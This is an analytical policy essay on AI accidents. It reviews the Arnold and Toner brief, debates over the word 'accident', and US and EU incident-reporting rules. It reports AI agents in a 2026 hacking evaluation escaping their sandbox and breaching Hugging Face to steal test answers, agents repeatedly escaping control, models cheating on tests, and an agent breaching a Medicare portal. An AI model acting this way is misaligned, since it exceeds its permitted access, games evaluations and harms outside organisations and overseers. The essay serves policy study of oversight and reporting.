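Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Commentators first blamed a brittle vision system. By their account, investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Uber's engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive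 who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* argues that automation has moved human error from the driver to the programmer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe look further back, at why the programmer made the error. Their test for a structural risk is whether the danger would remain if one person behaved differently. The Uber case only partly meets this test. An engineer who had left the brake enabled would have saved the pedestrian, but the same pressure might have led the unit to take some other safety shortcut.

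Arnold and Toner can answer much of this objection, since they name competitive pressure as a risk factor and use the Boeing 737 MAX to illustrate it. Their definition of an accident describes what happened, and an investigator can still ask why. But the definition cannot cover a case in which the AI works as intended and nobody misuses it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, for example, imagine AI that helps a country find its rival's hidden nuclear missiles. The rival, afraid of losing them, may strike first in a crisis.

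The difference also affects the remedy. Better engineering would do little for the nuclear case, which calls for agreements between governments. For cases like Uber's, Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend regulation and legal liability, but the brief's recommendations do not include liability.

### Does the word excuse negligence?

The AI researcher David Krueger objects to the word "accident" on moral grounds. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) is about existential risk, or "x-risk," the possibility that AI could destroy humanity. He expects the danger to come from companies that deploy AI recklessly because they gain from it while others bear most of the risk. He thinks "misuse" is the wrong word for this, since almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but that "accident" suggests nobody could have seen the harm coming and so excuses people who should have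 known better.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Shah thought that calling a problem with a company's product an "accident" leads people to ask why the company didn't deal with it, while calling it "structural" suggests that no particular company was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that "accident" would lead people to ask developers to be more careful and to overlook the incentives that make them careless.

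Ordinary usage does not settle the dispute. One commenter pointed out that road safety experts are giving up the word "accident" because it suggests that nobody is at fault, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety writes of "crashes." Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that President Carter's commission on the nuclear "Accident at Three Mile Island" assigned plenty of blame.

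Hoffmann's cases give Krueger's worry some support. Arkansas kept its algorithm despite complaints, and ETS accepted software that accused almost everyone. Both cases fit the definition of an accident, even though Arkansas and ETS ignored signs that something was wrong. A count of accidents would group them with failures that nobody could have predicted. Arnold and Toner do not use the word as an excuse, since they criticize Boeing for rushing the 737 MAX, but an official who adopts their term should record separately whether anyone had been warned.

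Krueger later clarified that the main problem was dividing all AI risk into accidents and misuse. Byrnes agreed that this division works badly for existential risk and gave the example of two countries whose AI systems wipe out humanity while fighting each other. Neither country wanted that result, but each system was doing what its side had asked, so neither term fits.

### A word for small and large failures

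Rob Bensinger, who also took part in that discussion, thought the real trouble with "accident" was that it sounds minor, like breaking a plate. Six years earlier, Lee Sharkey had thought it helped that the word was ordinary. In the October 2017 essay *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms*, Sharkey urged people who worried about AI to talk of "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk," because skeptics heard "AI risk" as science fiction. "AI accidents" puts a driverless car's crash, racially biased court software and a runaway superintelligent machine on the same scale. People can then agree that accidents need preventing and disagree only about how large they might become.

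One commenter objected that an accident is a departure from a system's normal behavior, while the most serious danger comes from systems whose normal behavior is destructive. The commenter had far more powerful machines in mind, but OptiVolt2 and the Starbucks program both fit this description. OptiVolt2 ran for weeks exactly as programmed before the turbines broke. Another commenter feared that researchers would relabel ordinary robotics as accident prevention to win safety funding, as chemists had relabeled their work "nanotechnology."

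Sharkey's scale is useful for starting a conversation with officials who would dismiss talk of extinction. It is less useful for choosing remedies, because failures at opposite ends of the scale may have little in common except that they were unintended. For example, a better test of how well a driverless car detects pedestrians will make the car safer, but engineers won't learn from it how to control an AI system that can recognize when it is being tested.

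### Accidents in a "normal" technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI accidents will happen but doubt that they require a special response. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with earlier technologies such as electricity. They argue that developers and the organizations that deploy AI should be mainly responsible for preventing accidents, and that in many cases the market will give them enough reason to do so. They want safety regulation to cover the cases where it doesn't.

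They defend this view with a history of driverless cars. Waymo, which had the strongest safety culture, became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and closed, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. This is better evidence on markets than the brief offers, but it comes from one industry, and Cruise's fall depended on a regulator as well as customers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that markets did less to discipline social media, where harms are much harder to trace to a product. Hoffmann's cases suggest another limit, because the people harmed by the Arkansas algorithm and the ETS software had not chosen those products and could not switch to others.

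Narayanan and Kapoor name three ways their optimism could prove wrong. Competition might be so intense that companies neglect safety. A company might be so large that its failure does enormous damage before the company suffers in the market. Or an AI agent belonging to a minor company might escape control and copy itself. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, so it doesn't cover the brief's stories of phantom missiles and misidentified school buses.

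Narayanan and Kapoor also define "accident" differently. If a system does what its designer or user specified, but the specification did not match what that person wanted, they call the failure misalignment. By their definition, Enercorp's first blackout was an accident and its second was not. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, because a system that took commands too literally would fail in minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. However, Gray Swan measured high rates of cheating in several 2026 models that companies released anyway. This weakens the argument, because it suggests that early failures do not always keep a system out of use.

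Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the position for a period of faster progress. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think people and organizations will change more slowly than the technology. They criticize resistance to driverless cars that are safer than human drivers. Accident counts could easily encourage such resistance if they aren't compared with those for human drivers. Making models behave well is only one of the defenses they want, and they consider resilience, society's ability to withstand failures and recover from them, the most neglected. For Enercorp's customers, resilience would mean a grid that could still supply power after false data or an incomplete objective had shut down several plants at once.

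## What did the brief ask governments to do, and what have they done?

Arnold and Toner made four recommendations to the US federal government and called them initial steps. Lawmakers have since done the most about the first, which was to share information on accidents, although US states and the European Union wrote the binding rules.

### Sharing information about accidents

Arnold and Toner reasoned that people cannot make AI safer without knowing when and how it fails. They asked the government to consider building a repository of reports on accidents and near misses. Their models for it included the National Transportation Safety Board's database of aviation accidents and the centers through which companies and government exchange warnings about cyberattacks. To get companies to contribute, the government could protect their commercial secrets, set common standards for reports or make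 some disclosures mandatory.

The safety board is an odd model for near misses because it mainly investigates accidents. American pilots report many close calls to a separate system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. One repository would struggle to serve both purposes, because investigators have to establish who did what and people who admit to near misses usually want protection. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a CSET follow-up, therefore proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, backs a federal database of voluntary reports.

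California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow in January 2027 and define an incident in essentially the same way (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). The EU's AI Act places a similar duty on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers news reports automatically.

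| Scheme | Who must report | What | How fast | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only some cases of deception by a model |
| New York and Illinois | Frontier developers | Essentially the same | 72 hours | Only some cases of deception by a model |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Serious incidents" | Without undue delay | No |
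| OECD monitor | Nobody | Incidents and hazards in the news | No deadline | Yes, as "hazards" |

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well agents built on two of its advanced models could attack computer systems. It had turned off the filters that normally block such activity and isolated the agents in a sandbox without internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to get the test answers. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to a lawsuit described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They gained access to five customer datasets.

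In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) considered whether the state laws covered the breach. (Mackenzie Arnold is not the brief's co-author.) The laws list four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, at minimum bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It applies only outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the breach might meet some of these conditions but doubted that it met them all. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported that California officials said the breach fell below the threshold.

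The fourth category sets a high bar and also has a practical flaw. The laws make the first report depend on whether a model was deceptive and what its behavior implies about catastrophic risk, but it takes an investigation to answer those questions. Even a report that qualifies has to contain little more than the date and a short summary.

OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, though it may not have had to. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious damage to property. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches also count, but its guidance isn't binding. The AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened its own investigation. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), from the research organization GovAI, points out that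 EU rules don't require an independent external investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

The public still learned much about this breach, because Hugging Face disclosed it and OpenAI published a technical report and let the evaluation group METR investigate. But when disclosure is voluntary, companies choose what to reveal. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. If both figures are right, at most about a third of the known cases had become public. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that every major AI laboratory faces this problem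 and that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

There is unusual agreement that the California law is too narrow. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, told Pho that the governor should have signed an earlier, broader bill. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the law. GovAI recommends that governments cover near misses and incidents during training and internal use, require independent investigations of the serious ones, and specify what data companies must preserve. Arnold and Llerena would allow more time to report events that need no emergency response, so that engineers can contain the problem before they write about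 it.

### Federal steps in October 2026

The White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, announced in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, it put a senior defense official in charge of designing the disclosure process, according to Hoefer. It told the companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

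It is unclear what law would support a punishment. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no federal statute clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. Thallam thinks Congress could create a reporting regime. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) describes a bill on transparency, independent evaluation and reporting that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July.

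The day after the task force met, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. The Hugging Face breach clearly fits this definition. So would an escape that stayed within OpenAI's own network, because the definition doesn't require harm to outsiders. The agencies also define near misses and provide channels for reporting them.

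This is the closest any government has come to the repository that Arnold and Toner wanted, but it covers a narrower class of failures. OptiVolt2, the fictional program that wore out a utility's turbines in a heat wave, would probably not count because it stayed within its permissions. The agencies also exclude actions that an attacker induced, much as the brief separates accidents from misuse.

Reporting deadlines do little good if companies are slow to notice an incident. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Even California's 15-day limit would have allowed most of that delay, because it runs from discovery.

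Hoefer also explains that companies may hesitate to be candid because a useful report records what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which plaintiffs and prosecutors also want to know. Arnold and Toner's offer of confidentiality covered commercial secrets but not this legal exposure. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* (2026) reports that in November the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Such protection could produce more reports, but a broad version would also shield a company that had ignored warnings. American aviation limits this risk by protecting only unintentional violations.

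### Systems that the reporting rules miss

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticize New York's law for defining the models it covers by the cost and computing power needed to train them. They argue that a system's risk is better judged by how much autonomy it has, what tools it can use and where people deploy it. They also point to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers can't see what happens when these models run on other people's computers, so they can't report incidents there. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A worm would be misuse, but developers would be equally unable to see an accident involving the same models. Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend along the whole supply chain, including the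 businesses that deploy AI.

The brief's scenarios support this objection. All twelve involve special-purpose products, such as a dispatch program for power plants or a skin-cancer app. The three state laws would not clearly require the makers of these products to report anything. Most of the harm that Hoffmann studied also came from ordinary systems.

The EU has a partial answer in a separate part of the AI Act, which will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of the electricity supply and the dispatch of emergency services. But a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the *National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Broader coverage would require thousands of small companies to decide what counts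 as an incident, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition as of July 2025.

### Safety research

Arnold and Toner wrote that government and industry were investing billions of dollars a year in AI research and development, but almost none of it in safety. They cited a 2019 article on AI and cybersecurity and gave no percentage. In 2024, CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated from publication counts that about 2% of AI research dealt with safety. That figure is only a rough guide to spending, because one paper can cost far more to produce than another.

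"AI Accidents" argues for public funding of safety research by pointing to encryption standards and airbag sensors, which it says federal money helped produce. There is also an economic reason for public funding. A company that discovers how to make models safer captures only part of the benefit, because competitors can copy the method. Companies therefore have too little reason to pay for such work, especially when the likely victims are strangers, as Hugging Face was, rather than customers.

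A 2021 defense law had called on the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy to invest in "trustworthy AI," but Arnold and Toner questioned how much money would follow. In 2023, the foundation opened a $20 million program on safe machine learning, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. These programs address the problems the brief described, but they are small.

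### Standards and testing

In 2021 there was no accepted definition of safe AI and no standard way to test a system for accident risk. Arnold and Toner asked Congress to fund a National AI Testbed at NIST, a digital platform with standard datasets, code and test environments where companies and agencies could stress-test their systems. NIST has since built tools that do part of this job. Its free Dioptra software, released in 2024, mostly addresses robustness by helping users measure how well a model withstands attacks.

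OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face to steal the answers to a standard test, which exposed a weakness in the testbed idea. A capable agent could attack a national testbed for the same reason, and developers could train their models on its public datasets until the scores meant little. The testbed would need secret tests that change often, as well as standard ones.

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, as the 2021 defense law required. The framework is voluntary and describes how organizations should identify, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems. It sets no safety level that a product must meet, so a company can follow it and still release a dangerous product. NIST also houses the federal center for testing advanced models, which opened as the US AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.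 In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed incident information sharing as an area for future work, more than five years after the brief called for such sharing.

Independent audits go further than a framework because someone outside the company checks its work. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies have also committed in a White House accord to controls and audits.

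How much an audit adds depends on what the auditor can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine internal use of AI and interview staff, as well as test released products. Internal use matters because the agents in the Hugging Face breach were running inside OpenAI's research environment. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records might also have noticed how many incidents the company had not disclosed.

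### Work across borders

Arnold and Toner wanted the United States to work with its allies through research alliances, standards bodies and the OECD. They added that accidents might be an opportunity to engage with China, which faces the same risks. In November 2024, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and the EU, launched a network of national AI safety institutes to develop common testing methods, but China did not join.

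American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment would not have prevented the war in the brief's missile defense scenario, because the American software fires only interceptors and human commanders in China order the retaliation. Preventing such a war would require a quick way to warn the other side that a machine had made a mistake.

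Even friendly governments lack reliable channels of this kind. After an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, the company waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. According to Arnold and Llerena, the EU's AI Act lets European authorities exchange confidential information with other countries under agreements, which could give the US government access to reports that American law doesn't require. Some US state laws, however, restrict what officials can share about companies' internal use of AI.

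### What the recommendations leave out

Arnold and Toner say competitive pressure makes accidents more likely, and they write that smart policy can "provide incentives for private actors to use AI safely." Yet they propose no liability rule, license or minimum safety requirement. Apart from possible mandatory disclosure, none of their recommendations would make a careless company worse off.

There are good reasons to start by collecting information. In 2021, officials knew little about which AI systems would cause harm or which precautions worked, so detailed safety requirements might have written the wrong practices into law. Reporting incidents is less burdensome, and it gives courts, insurers and regulators the evidence they need to set sensible rules later. Arnold and Llerena add that records of real incidents can help settle disputes that are partly political and partly factual. Arnold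 and Toner presented their list as the start of a policy agenda, so leaving out stronger measures doesn't mean they opposed them.

But better information does not change who pays for an accident. Suppose a precaution costs a company $1 million and lowers the chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $5 million to society. If the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, it saves just $500,000 on average, which is less than the precaution costs. A perfect incident database would help the company estimate the odds, but it would still lose money by taking the precaution.

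Lack of information may not have been OpenAI's main problem. California's complaint alleges that, in the weeks before the breach, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. If it ignored those signs, a repository of other companies' accidents would probably not have helped.

Existing law only partly substitutes for liability. The main federal law on computer hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when a company's agents act on their own. California instead relied on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. These would total $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, but it could count far more violations. The state also wants OpenAI's profits from the alleged practices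 and a court order to change them.

A minimum requirement could be simple. The October practices for companies already include restricting an agent's network access to an approved list where possible and building mechanisms that can stop the agent quickly. Congress could make both mandatory for tests of hacking ability, even without a complete theory of safe AI.
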